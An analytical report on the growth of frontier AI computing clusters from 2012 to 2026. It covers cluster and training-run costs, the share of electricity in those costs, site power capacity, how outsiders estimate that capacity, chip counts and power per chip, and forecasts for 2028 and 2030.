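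The computing speed of the same clusters grew 2.5 times a year in 16-bit. Dividing by the growth in cost gives the gain per dollar:

2.5 / 1.9 ≈ 1.32, or 32% a year

On a log scale, larger budgets account for ln 1.9 / ln 2.5, or 70%, of the growth in compute, and compute per dollar accounts for the other 30%. Combining the opposite ends of the two 90% intervals gives a range of 59–85% for the budget share. The true uncertainty could be larger, because the researchers expect any one cost estimate to be off by a factor of up to about three.

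The clusters at the two ends of the period show how much prices matter. Summit, a US government supercomputer that led the dataset in 2019, cost about $200 million. Colossus, which the AI company xAI built in Memphis, had cost about $7 billion by March 2025. Colossus had 57 times Summit's 16-bit speed and cost 35 times as much, so speed per dollar rose by only 8% a year. But Summit's owner reportedly got close to half off the price of its GPUs, a discount that commercial buyers could not expect. The trend across all 57 leading clusters is a better guide than this pair, although it was calculated assuming a uniform 15% discount for nearly every buyer.

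### What a training run costs

A cluster outlasts any one training run, so the cost of a run is only part of the cost of the cluster. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) calculated the cost of each run as the value its hardware lost during training plus the cost of energy. They assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips appear. At that rate, three months on a new $1 billion cluster costs about $80 million before energy. They estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million, on hardware that had cost $800 million to buy.

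The cost of frontier runs, defined as those among the ten largest by compute when the model came out, grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Using cloud rental prices instead roughly doubled the estimated cost of each run but hardly changed the growth factor, which was 2.5 a year. Leaving out models trained on TPUs, whose costs are harder to estimate, raised the factor to about 2.9.

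Training costs grew faster than cluster costs partly because runs became longer. Cottier and colleagues cite growth in training time of 1.2 times a year. Multiplying that by the growth in cluster costs, 1.9 times a year, gives about 2.3, close to the 2.4 for training costs. Pilz and colleagues also attribute the gap to rising staff costs, but the 2.4 figure includes only hardware and energy.

The latest estimate is higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, gives growth of 3.5 times a year in training costs and 5 times a year in the training compute of frontier language models since 2020. Some of the difference from the earlier study's 2.4 times a year may come from the choice of models and years, because that study ended with models published in 2023 and included image and game-playing systems.

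All three sets of figures give budgets the larger share of the growth.

| What grew | Compute, per year | Spending, per year | Implied gain per dollar | Log share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading clusters, 2019–2025 | 2.5× | 1.9× | 32% | 70% |
| Frontier training runs, latest rates | 5× | 3.5× | 43% | 78% |
| All AI chips sold, Q1 2023–Q4 2025 | 3.8× | 2.7× | 40% | 75% |

The second row assumes that Epoch AI's two rates cover the same models and years. The third uses only the first and last quarters of the chip sales data, between which quarterly spending rose from $3.8 billion to $60.1 billion. That spending includes chips that companies bought to run finished models. The rows also share some price data, so they aren't independent confirmations.

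### What AI companies spend on compute

AI developers' accounts show the same growth and don't require estimates of chip prices. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That quarter's spending exceeded the $8.945 billion that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports for the first half of the year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending grows 4 times a year, compared with 3 times for OpenAI. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

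These totals include research and the cost of serving customers, so they are a poor guide to the size of any one training run. They may also overstate the growth in compute, since about $5 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter spending went on more expensive short-term compute, according to the research firm Sacra. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it on compute and infrastructure, and expects its own long-term capacity to be cheaper (Nolan).

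Budgets can't keep multiplying at this rate for long. Industry-wide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year (Epoch AI). In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The companies can still borrow, and an August analysis of Anthropic's expansion concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. If budgets grew more slowly, improvements in compute per dollar would account for a larger share of the growth in compute.

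### The small share of electricity

Cottier and colleagues also divided the compute cost of frontier runs into its parts. The average shares, rounded, were:

| Component | Share of compute cost |
|---|---|
| Accelerator chips | 44% |
| Rest of the server, including the seller's markup | 29% |
| Network between servers | 17% |
| Energy | 9% |

In the same study, energy makes up a smaller share, 2–6%, of the whole cost of developing four models, which includes experiments and research staff. Staff accounted for 29–49% of that total. The 9% figure is the relevant one for working out what a compute budget buys.

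More recent data give a similar result. Epoch AI modeled a US data center with 1 GW of IT capacity, an average load of 71%, a PUE of 1.14 and electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. It would use about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, at a cost of $590 million. With capital costs spread over the life of the equipment, the data center would cost about $8.5 billion a year, so electricity is about 7% of the total. If the IT equipment lasted only three years, the annual total would rise to $13 billion and electricity's share would fall to about 5%.

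At 30% a year, compute per watt doubles in about two and a half years. How much this raises compute per dollar depends on whether chips use less power or run faster. If a new chip had the same price and speed as the old one but used half the power, the electricity bill would halve and the total cost would fall by about 3.5%, so the same budget would buy about 4% more compute. If the new chip instead ran twice as fast at the same price and power, the same budget would buy twice as much compute.

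A site that needs less power also needs less cooling and electrical equipment, a saving that the electricity bill leaves out. In an earlier estimate, Epoch AI put capital costs other than IT hardware at about $14 billion per gigawatt of server power, or about $1.8 billion a year over the life of the facility. If all of it scaled with power, the same budget would buy about 16% more compute with the low-power chip, still far less than the gain from a faster chip. An owner who can't get more power at a site would value the low-power chip much more, because the site could then run twice as many chips.

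In the leading clusters, compute per dollar rose 32% a year and compute per watt rose 34%, so a dollar of hardware needed about as much power as before. The clusters' power therefore grew roughly in line with their hardware budgets, which nearly doubled every year.

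## Power capacity of the largest clusters

This yearly doubling took the leading clusters from 13 MW in 2019 to about 300 MW in early 2025. Three sites now have roughly a gigawatt each. The table lists some of the largest systems since 2012, along with AlexNet's two graphics cards.

| Date | System | Power | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet's two GPUs | 0.0005 MW | Chips only | Rated power |
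| 2012 | Google's 16,000-core network | 0.3–0.6 MW | Servers | Rough calculation |
| 2013 | Tianhe-2 | 24 MW | Unclear | Reported |
| 2019 | Summit | 13 MW | Unclear | Reported |
| 2023 | GPT-4's training cluster | 22 MW | Facility | Estimated |
| 2024 | Colossus 1, first phase | 150 MW | Facility | Reported |
| March 2025 | Colossus 1, second phase | 300 MW | Facility | Estimated |
| Nov. 2026 | Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | IT equipment | Estimated |
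| Nov. 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 MW | IT equipment | Estimated |
| Nov. 2026 | New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | IT equipment | Estimated |

AlexNet's two cards were rated at 488 W together, so the whole computer needed perhaps 1 kW. In the same year, Google researchers trained a neural network on 16,000 ordinary processor cores in 1,000 servers. The servers would have needed 300 to 600 kW in total, assuming 300 to 600 W each, a plausible range for the time.

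Summit and Tianhe-2, a Chinese government supercomputer, were built for scientific research, but Pilz and colleagues included them in the data because their chips could also train AI models. The figures for GPT-4 and the first phase of Colossus 1 come from *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organization, with analysis from Epoch AI. The date for GPT-4 is the year of its release.

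The last three rows come from Epoch AI's ranking of November 6, 2026. New Carlisle is an Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, and Stargate Abilene is an Oracle site in Texas that OpenAI uses. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

The order of the top two depends on whether they are ranked by IT power or facility power. With Epoch AI's default allowances for cooling and other overhead, facility power would be about 1,240 MW for New Carlisle and 1,320 MW for Colossus 2, because the default is lower for Amazon. For Colossus 1 in March 2025, Pilz and colleagues put facility power at about 300 MW, while Epoch AI gives 278 MW of IT power, which would mean almost 390 MW for the facility at the default overhead.

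### How outsiders estimate power

Few owners publish the power capacity of their sites, so researchers work it out from the chips, the cooling equipment and official documents. If they know how many chips a site has, Epoch AI uses this formula, which includes its allowance of 1.14 for IT equipment outside the servers:

**IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14**

The first phase of Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100s, each accounting for 1.275 kW of server power. The formula gives 145 MW, close to the 139 MW in Epoch AI's data.

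Epoch AI considers this method more reliable than the alternative, but chip counts are harder to obtain than satellite images. The chips in a modern AI data center give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually stands outside the building or on its roof. Researchers identify the type of equipment and count the units and their fans. They then estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. IT power follows from the total:

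**IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead**

The division is necessary because power supplies and lighting also produce heat. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, at one building of a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, and estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to a cooling capacity of about 212 MW.

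Diesel backup generators pollute the air, so owners generally need a permit to install them, and the application lists their number and size. These generators can often supply a site's full peak load, so their total capacity is a guide to the site's power. This is becoming less true of the largest sites, some of which have much less backup capacity than peak power.

Epoch AI estimates that Stargate Abilene has 147 MW of facility power per building. Its six sources, including the grid substations, cooling equipment and gas turbines on site, implied between 139 and 190 MW.

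The cooling method can give estimates that are far off if researchers misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The method doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. The Federation of American Scientists, a US science policy organization, points out in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyze the images. This makes it harder for others to repeat the work.

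The cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of other estimates of site power, where Epoch AI could compare them. These comparisons make the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI had adjusted it using the same data. Epoch AI's overall error estimate is wider, with the model expected to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For New Carlisle, this gives a range of about 740 to 1,450 MW, so Colossus 2, whose owner has disclosed more details, could be the larger site even in IT power. Another recent Epoch AI figure for the largest site, about 1,200 MW of IT power, is also within this range.

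### How fast power has grown

Three sets of data give similar growth rates, although they measure different things.

| What grew | Period | Power per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading clusters, facility power | 2019–2025 | 2.0× | 1.6–2.2× |
| Ten largest training runs, facility power | About 2010–2025 | 2.1× | 2.0–2.3× |
| Record site, IT power | Aug. 2024–June 2026 | 2.3× | 1.9–2.7× |

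Pilz and colleagues fitted an exponential trend to the power of every system in their data that was among the world's ten fastest in 16-bit arithmetic when it started operating. There were 57 such systems between January 2019 and the end of February 2025. The record for power grew more slowly than this trend, rising 23-fold from Summit in January 2019 to Colossus 1 in March 2025, or by a factor of 1.7 a year.

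Part of that rise may come from the mix of reported and calculated values. Summit's 13 MW must be based on a reported figure, because the researchers' formula would give about 20 MW. They used the formula for Colossus 1, and using it for both would reduce the growth from 23-fold to 15-fold. Some reported values also cover only IT equipment, while others cover the whole facility. For many government machines, the only published figure was the average power during a benchmark test. The researchers multiplied that average by 1.5 to approximate the peak, then added power for cooling and other overhead.

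The data cover only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity, and coverage varies by company. Pilz and colleagues estimated that the data included 43% of Meta's capacity, less than 4% of Google's TPUs, and none of Apple's capacity. Only about half of the 25 largest training runs had a matching cluster in the data.

Later data suggest that some large company sites were missing from the dataset. The leading cluster in it in June 2023 was Frontier, a US government supercomputer that needed 40 MW. Epoch AI now estimates that a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, already had 79 MW of IT power in January 2023, and that a Microsoft site used by OpenAI had 95 MW by the end of that June. These sites may not have worked as single clusters. If they did, the jump from 40 MW in mid-2024 to 300 MW in early 2025 was less sudden than the dataset shows.

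EPRI estimated the peak power of the facilities used for the largest training runs. For models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, power grew by a factor of 2.1 a year over about 15 years. For the five largest at any time, it grew by a factor of 2.2 a year from 2018. Both trends include only models whose developers disclosed enough about their hardware to estimate power.

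The largest training run in EPRI's data was for xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. It used at least 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1 and drew about 150 MW, seven times as much as GPT-4's training. Some strong models needed far less power to train. DeepSeek-V3, which matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on benchmarks, needed about 3 MW.

Power grew more slowly than training compute because runs became longer and chips more efficient. EPRI illustrates this with rounded annual rates:

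4 (compute) / 1.26 (duration) / 1.4 (efficiency) ≈ 2.27

If two training runs need the same total compute on the same type of chip, the one that takes twice as long needs half as many chips at a time, and so half the power.

In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for IT power at a single site had doubled every 10 months since mid-2024.

| Date | Record site | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 237 MW |
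| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 MW |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 398 MW |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 MW |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 MW |

The growth rate of 2.3 times a year is estimated from these six points, two of which are New Carlisle exceeding its own earlier record. Both the power and the dates are uncertain. A site may have started up to six months earlier or later than estimated, or occasionally more. When Epoch AI varied the figures at random within their likely errors and refitted the trend 10,000 times, most of the growth rates were between 1.5 and 2.9 times a year.

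New Carlisle has since regained the record with 1,037 MW, a capacity that Epoch AI's September data projected for October. Adding that point to the regression lowers the estimated growth rate to about 2.15 times a year, or a doubling every 11 months.

Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at one site doubled every 7 months, or grew by a factor of 3.3 a year. Randomly varying the data gave a range of 2.3 to 5.1 for the yearly factor. Compute can grow faster than power because newer chips do more computation per watt, but different sites often hold the records for compute and power. In late May 2026, Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio had the most compute, equivalent to 760,000 H100s, while New Carlisle had nearly twice as much power but compute equivalent to only 690,000 H100s.

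The two trends are also not independent, because Epoch AI estimates the compute of most sites from their power and the efficiency of the chips the owner probably uses. An error in the power estimate therefore carries over to the compute estimate.

The other trends in this section share sources too. Epoch AI staff worked on the study by Pilz and colleagues, and EPRI used Epoch AI's data on training runs, so their agreement that power roughly doubles each year is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated groups would be. Still, the rise from tens of megawatts to around a gigawatt is far larger than the likely errors in individual estimates.

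Record sites also account for a small share of the industry's power capacity. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of all AI data centers at about 30 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2025. New Carlisle, the record site at the end of that quarter, had about 750 MW including overhead, or 2.5% of the total.

### Growth since 2012

The long-run growth rate depends heavily on which system is used as the starting point. The table compares four starting points with New Carlisle in late 2026, using New Carlisle's IT power for the first two rows and its estimated facility power for the others.

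| Starting point | Power at the start | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | About 1 kW | 1,000,000× | 2.7× |
| Google's 16,000 cores, 2012 | 300–600 kW | 1,700–3,500× | 1.7–1.8× |
| Tianhe-2, 2013 | 24 MW | 52× | 1.35× |
| Summit, 2019 | 13 MW | 96× | 1.8× |

AlexNet gives the highest rate because it ran on a machine that was very small even for 2012. Google's system needed several hundred times as much power that year. The million-fold increase since AlexNet reflects both the growth of large computers and AI developers' move to them from desktop machines.

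Measuring from Tianhe-2 gives the lowest growth rate because governments were already building machines that needed tens of megawatts, though not mainly for AI. From Tianhe-2 in 2013 to Frontier in 2022, the power of the largest machines rose from 24 to 40 MW, or about 6% a year. From Frontier to New Carlisle, as companies started to build the largest machines for AI, it rose 31-fold in a little over four years, or by a factor of 2.2 a year.

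For training runs, EPRI's growth rate of 2.1 times a year is a better long-run figure than any in the table, because it draws on many models instead of one starting point. It also compares training runs only with other training runs, whereas New Carlisle is a whole site.

### Forecasts for 2028 and 2030

In August 2025 EPRI forecast that the largest training runs would need 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. It assumed that training compute would keep growing 4.2-fold a year and hardware efficiency by 33–52% a year. For the upper efficiency figure, it assumed that developers would move from 16-bit to 8-bit training over five years, which Epoch AI now assumes most have already done.

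EPRI expected power to grow faster than before, at 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, mainly because training runs can't keep getting longer at the same rate. Many recent runs had lasted around 100 days. An earlier analysis cited by EPRI found that a run should not last more than 14 to 15 months, because a developer who started later with better chips and methods could overtake it. EPRI therefore assumed that duration would grow only 10–20% a year, down from 25–50%. If developers accept slower growth in compute instead of building larger clusters to compensate, power will grow more slowly than forecast.

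The ranges for 2028 and 2030 also depend on the starting level. They match growth from about 80 MW at the start of 2025, where EPRI's historical trend line ended. Grok 3 had already used 150 MW, and the same growth rates from that level would give 1.6 to 3.7 GW at the start of 2028.

EPRI also listed plans for several large sites, which can now be compared with what their owners built. EPRI's figures cover the whole facility, while Epoch AI's cover only IT equipment.

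| Site | Plan in August 2025 | IT power since then |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 450 MW in 2025, later 2,200 MW | 626 MW in December 2025, 1,037 MW in November 2026; 1,925 MW planned for 2028 |
| Stargate Abilene | 200 MW in 2025, 1,200 MW in 2026 | 211 MW in December 2025, 824 MW in November 2026 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 1,500 MW by 2027, possibly delayed or canceled | 369 MW in April 2026; 2,263 MW planned for 2028 |
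| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 1,500 MW by the end of 2027 | 1,632 MW planned for 2028 |

New Carlisle grew at least as fast as planned in 2025. Abilene's 824 MW of IT power corresponds to about 1,150 MW for the whole facility, so the site was nearly complete by November 2026, as planned. Fairwater Wisconsin is behind its original schedule, but Microsoft now plans a larger site.

Existing sites could already power a training run at the low end of the 2028 forecast. New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene each have more than 1 gigawatt of facility power, which would be enough if the owner devoted the whole site to the run. By 2028, Fairwater Wisconsin would have about 2.7 gigawatts including overhead, more than the high end of the forecast.

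A developer may not use a whole site for one training run. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025, the largest company clusters had about ten times the computing speed that the largest known training runs needed. Grok 3, which used all of Colossus 1's first phase, was an exception. EPRI's forecast implies runs of about 340 to 570 MW in November 2026, at most half of Abilene's facility power. The sites are therefore ahead of the forecast, but the available data don't show whether the runs are too.

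Plans for 2028 may also fall through. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute, a data center research and certification organization, predicts that developers will build only half of the proposed data centers above 100 MW, and that half of those will reach their planned capacity. It concludes that about 25% of the planned power will be in use. That figure seems too low given Uptime's own assumptions, because it leaves out the power used by sites that open but fall short of their plans. The estimate also covers proposals of every kind, whereas Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has begun and completion is reasonably likely.

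The power record may grow more slowly than it has in the past, even if the owners finish their sites on time. In September 2026 Epoch AI identified five expansions or new sites that would set records by May 2028, starting with the one at New Carlisle in October. The first two roughly follow the historical trend, but the three planned for 2028 have only about half the power expected from it. Fairwater Wisconsin is projected to have 2,263 MW of IT power in May 2028, compared with about 4,600 MW on the trend. A trend line allowed to change slope does so where the projections begin, and after that it grows by a factor of only 1.5 a year.

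Epoch AI regards this as weak evidence of a slowdown and believes it has found most of the sites that will set records through 2028. But it notes in *AI data centers* that the largest sites can go from empty land to operation in under two years. A site that holds the record in mid-2028 might therefore not have been under construction in September 2026.

If record power grew by a factor of 1.5 each year after Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site would have about 5 gigawatts of facility power at the start of 2030, near the low end of the range forecast for 2030. To reach 16 gigawatts by then, record power would have to roughly triple each year, faster than any of the measured trends. The simpler forecast by Pilz and colleagues, which doubles the power of Colossus 1 every year, gives 9 gigawatts in June 2030. They expected permits, equipment supply and local opposition to make that much power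 difficult to get at a single location.

A developer could also spread one training run over several sites. Google trained its Gemini 1.5 models across data centers in more than one metropolitan area, and EPRI reports that Google has built training clusters whose sites are 15 to 50 miles apart. The sites must exchange model updates throughout training, which requires large fiber-optic links and gets slower with distance. Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometers, but it expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts first.

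## Chip counts and power per chip

A site's power can grow because it holds more chips or because each chip draws more. From 2019 to early 2025, the number of chips in the leading clusters grew by a factor of 1.6 a year and the power per chip by a factor of 1.13 to 1.25, depending on the method. The increase in chip count therefore accounts for about 70–80% of the growth in power. Of the two largest sites since then, New Carlisle has over a million fairly low-power Amazon chips, while Colossus 2 has about half as many chips, made by Nvidia, that each draw more than twice as much power.

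### From two chips to a million

| Date | System | Chips | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 2 | GTX 580 |
| 2013 | Tianhe-2 | 48,000 | Intel Xeon Phi |
| 2019 | Summit | 27,648 | V100 |
| 2020 | Microsoft's cluster for OpenAI | 10,000 | V100 |
| 2022 | GPT-4's training cluster | About 25,000 | A100 |
| Sept. 2024 | Colossus 1, first phase | 100,000 | H100 |
| March 2025 | Colossus 1, second phase | 200,000 | H100 and H200 |
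| Nov. 2026 | Stargate Abilene | 403,200 | Blackwell |
| Nov. 2026 | Colossus 2 | About 584,000 | Blackwell |
| Nov. 2026 | New Carlisle | About 1.15 million | Mostly Trainium2 |

The chip counts for OpenAI's early models are uncertain. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on part of a Microsoft cluster, presumably the 10,000-GPU cluster that Microsoft announced in May 2020, so the run may have used fewer than 10,000. The count of 25,000 A100s for GPT-4 comes from a 2023 report by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. It fits EPRI's estimate of 22 MW, which works out to 880 W of facility power per chip, or 2.2 times the A100's rating of 400 W. But EPRI may have based its estimate on the same count.

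Pilz and colleagues found that chip counts in the leading clusters grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 1.8. The record chip count grew more slowly from Summit to Colossus 1, by 38% a year. Summit was unusually large for 2019, when few systems had more than 10,000 chips. The researchers expect that including systems from before 2019 would lower the growth rate. Tianhe-2 had more chips than Summit six years earlier, but its chips were too slow for it to rank among the ten fastest systems in 2019.

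The latest chip counts are partly inferred. The Abilene count comes from Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data, and works out to 50,400 GPUs in each of eight buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates from construction progress that the last two buildings opened around November 1.

The stock market filing by Colossus 2's owner lists 110,000 GB200s, 110,000 GB300s and at least 220,000 more GB300s, for a total of at least 440,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimated that all of these were running by June 2026, with 946 MW of IT power and computing capacity equal to 1.11 million H100s. Epoch AI has since raised its estimates to 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which put the site ahead of New Carlisle in both power and computing capacity. Each Blackwell chip counts as 2.53 H100s, so the new total implies about 584,000 chips.

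New Carlisle has between 1.15 and 1.2 million chips, depending on which type its two newest buildings hold. Globaia lists 1,044,980 Trainium2 chips. At 0.656 H100-equivalents each, they total 686,000, the figure that Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* gives for the first 16 buildings. Two more buildings opened in October and added 127 MW and about 132,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI probably assumed that these hold Amazon's newer Trainium3, because their ratio of compute to power matches the one it uses for future Trainium3 buildings. That would mean about 104,000 more chips at Amazon's listed speed for Trainium3. If the buildings hold Trainium2 instead, their power would be enough for about 146,000.

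An older figure of a million Trainium2 chips counts chips spread over three states. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* that Claude was running on that many in October 2025, when Amazon had about 500,000 in Indiana.

### Why each chip draws more power

| Chip | Rated power | Dies | Rated power per die | Transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
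| GTX 580 (2010) | 244 W | 1 | 244 W | 3 billion |
| V100 (2017) | 300 W | 1 | 300 W | 21 billion |
| A100 (2020) | 400 W | 1 | 400 W | 54 billion |
| H100 (2022) | 700 W | 1 | 700 W | 80 billion |
| B200 (2024) | 1,000 W | 2 | 500 W | 208 billion |
| Rubin (2026) | 1,800–2,300 W | 2 | 900–1,150 W | 336 billion |

Rated power per chip rose 3% a year from the GTX 580 to the V100, 18% a year from the V100 to the H100, and 27–35% a year from the H100 to Rubin. Nvidia also sells higher-power versions of Blackwell, the GB200 at 1,200 W and the GB300 at 1,400 W.

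The machines that print circuits onto silicon can expose at most about 858 square millimeters at a time, which limits the size of a die, a single piece of silicon. The V100 and H100 dies are both close to this limit, at about 815 square millimeters. The H100 has 3.8 times as many transistors as the V100, but power per transistor fell by only 38%, so the H100 uses 2.3 times as much power.

Part of that increase came from Nvidia's decision to raise the clock speed of the matrix units, from 1.41 GHz in the A100 to 1.83 GHz in the H100. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, so power rises by a larger percentage than speed. Nvidia also sold an H100 for standard server slots, rated at 350 W, half the full version's power, with 76% of its peak 16-bit speed. This suggests that the second 350 W adds much less speed than the first, though the comparison is imperfect because the 350 W card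 has fewer active cores and slower memory and probably can't sustain its peak speed.

Buyers still want the extra speed because electricity is a small part of the total cost, so running an expensive chip faster is often cheaper than buying another. The incentive reverses if the site is short of power, as it did for Meta's GB200s.

Nvidia got around the size limit in the B200 by putting two dies in one package, the unit mounted on a circuit board. The dies exchange 10 terabytes per second, over five times the 1.8 terabytes per second the package exchanges with other GPUs in its rack. Sending data a few millimeters within a package also takes less energy per bit than sending it to another package. The two dies can therefore work as one large chip, and a training run needs fewer separate chips exchanging results.

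More and faster memory also adds to the heat. A chip's rated power includes the memory stacks in its package, which use about 4 picojoules for each bit they transfer. The H100's memory therefore needs about 107 W at its full speed of 3.35 terabytes per second. Rubin's memory is roughly six times as fast and would need more than 600 W at the same energy per bit, though newer memory uses somewhat less.

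### Splitting the growth in power

Pilz and colleagues did not report a trend in power per chip, but it follows from two that they did. From 2019 to 2025, the 16-bit speed of each chip in the leading clusters rose 1.6 times a year, and facility compute per watt rose 1.34 times. Dividing speed per chip by compute per watt gives power per chip:

1.6 / 1.34 ≈ 1.19

Multiplying by the growth in chip counts gives the growth in total power:

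1.19 × 1.6 ≈ 1.9

This is close to the measured 2.0, but the match is not independent evidence. The researchers calculated compute per watt by dividing each cluster's speed by the same power figures that the match appears to confirm. Any difference comes from rounding and fitting each trend separately.

The table compares this estimate with two others.

| Method | Growth in power per chip | Log share of chip count in power growth |
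|---|---|---|
| Total power divided by chip count | 1.25× a year | 68% |
| Speed per chip divided by compute per watt | 1.19× a year | 73% |
| Ratings from V100 to H100, with better cooling | 1.13× a year | 79% |

The chip ratings may give the lowest figure because the other two methods depend on reported power figures for early systems. Summit's reported 13 MW, for example, is well below what the researchers' formula would give, which makes later growth look faster. The chip trend is also uncertain. If total power grows 2.0 times a year, the trend's 90% interval implies that between 58% and 85% of the growth comes from using more chips.

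Based on the same figures, better efficiency accounts for 62% of the 1.6-fold yearly gain in speed per chip and higher power for 38%, measured on a log scale. A buyer who compares chips only by speed would therefore overestimate the progress in efficiency.

The next table shows the growth from Colossus 1, which had 200,000 chips and 278 MW of IT power in March 2025, to the three largest sites in November 2026.

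| Site | Chips | IT power per chip | Total IT power | Log share of chip count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | 2.0× | 1.5× | 3.0× | 65% |
| Colossus 2 | 2.9× | 1.5× | 4.5× | 71% |
| New Carlisle | 5.7× | 0.65× | 3.7× | 133% |

The two Nvidia sites are close to the earlier split. At New Carlisle, the share exceeds 100% because each chip draws less power, but the site has so many more chips that its total power still rose.

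These shares also depend on whether chips or dies are counted. An H100 has one large die and a Blackwell chip has two, so Colossus 2 has about 5.8 times as many dies as Colossus 1, and each die accounts for less power than in Colossus 1. If dies are counted, the increase in their number explains all of the growth in power between the two sites.

Power per chip is now rising faster than Pilz and colleagues expected. If their trends continued, the leading cluster in June 2030 would have 2 million chips and need 9 gigawatts, or 4.5 kW of facility power per chip. A Rubin GPU already needs about 4.4 kW at its lower setting, based on Epoch AI's multipliers. Elon Musk wants SpaceX's capacity to be closer to 10 gigawatts than 5 by the end of 2027, The Decoder reports in *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. That would take a similar number of chips to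 the 2030 forecast, but across the whole company instead of in one cluster.

### New Carlisle and Colossus 2

According to Epoch AI's early November figures, Colossus 2 had 9% less power than New Carlisle but 36% more compute. In the latest figures, it has 20% more power and 80% more compute.

| | New Carlisle | Colossus 2 | Stargate Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | About 1.15 million | About 584,000 | 403,200 |
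| IT power | 1,037 MW | 1,246 MW | 824 MW |
| IT power per chip | About 900 W | About 2,130 W | 2,040 W |
| H100-equivalents | 818,000 | 1,475,000 | 1,019,000 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.71 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| H100-equivalents per MW | 789 | 1,184 | 1,237 |

Colossus 2 has 50% more computing capacity per megawatt than New Carlisle. The small gap between Colossus 2 and Abilene probably doesn't reflect a real difference in efficiency, since both use the same generation of chips. Epoch AI also used different methods to get their IT power, calculating it from the owner's server figures for Colossus 2 and using a published figure of 103 MW per building for Abilene.

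Sherwood News' *Amazon building 30 data centers in Indiana running its custom chips* reports that Amazon planned to use more chips, each less powerful than Nvidia's, and thought it could outperform on power and efficiency. In Epoch AI's data, Amazon's Trainium2 gives 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt. This is slightly more than the 719 for the H100s at Colossus 1, but 35% less than the 1,163 for GB200s, which are from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell.

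A site with low power per chip can still be efficient. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists 125,600 of Google's TPUv7 chips, 210 MW and 293,000 H100-equivalents at Lake Mariner, a site that Anthropic uses. That is about 1,670 W of IT power per chip, less than a Blackwell chip needs, and about 1,395 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

Power and chip figures are more reliable for some sites than for others. *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI's June 2026 analysis of computing capacity, lists Colossus 1 and 2 among the few sites whose owner disclosed chip types and counts. Outside estimates support the disclosure. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 chillers, with roughly 200 MW of cooling capacity, and concluded that this was enough for about 110,000 GB200s. The owner's filing later gave the same number of chips and 210 MW.

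Amazon has confirmed only the first half million chips at New Carlisle. Epoch AI assumes that the first three groups of buildings to open all hold Trainium2, so its ratio of compute to power is the same for each. The IT power is 871 W per chip. Dividing that by Epoch AI's usual multipliers gives almost exactly 500 W for the chip itself, which is probably an assumed rating. If the true figure were 600 W, the same power would run a sixth fewer chips.

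H100-equivalents per megawatt also leaves out several things that affect training:

- **Cooling.** With Epoch AI's default overheads of 1.4 for Colossus 2 and 1.2 for New Carlisle, which cools its servers directly with air, the sites have about 846 and 658 H100-equivalents per megawatt of facility power. Colossus 2's lead falls from 50% to 29%.
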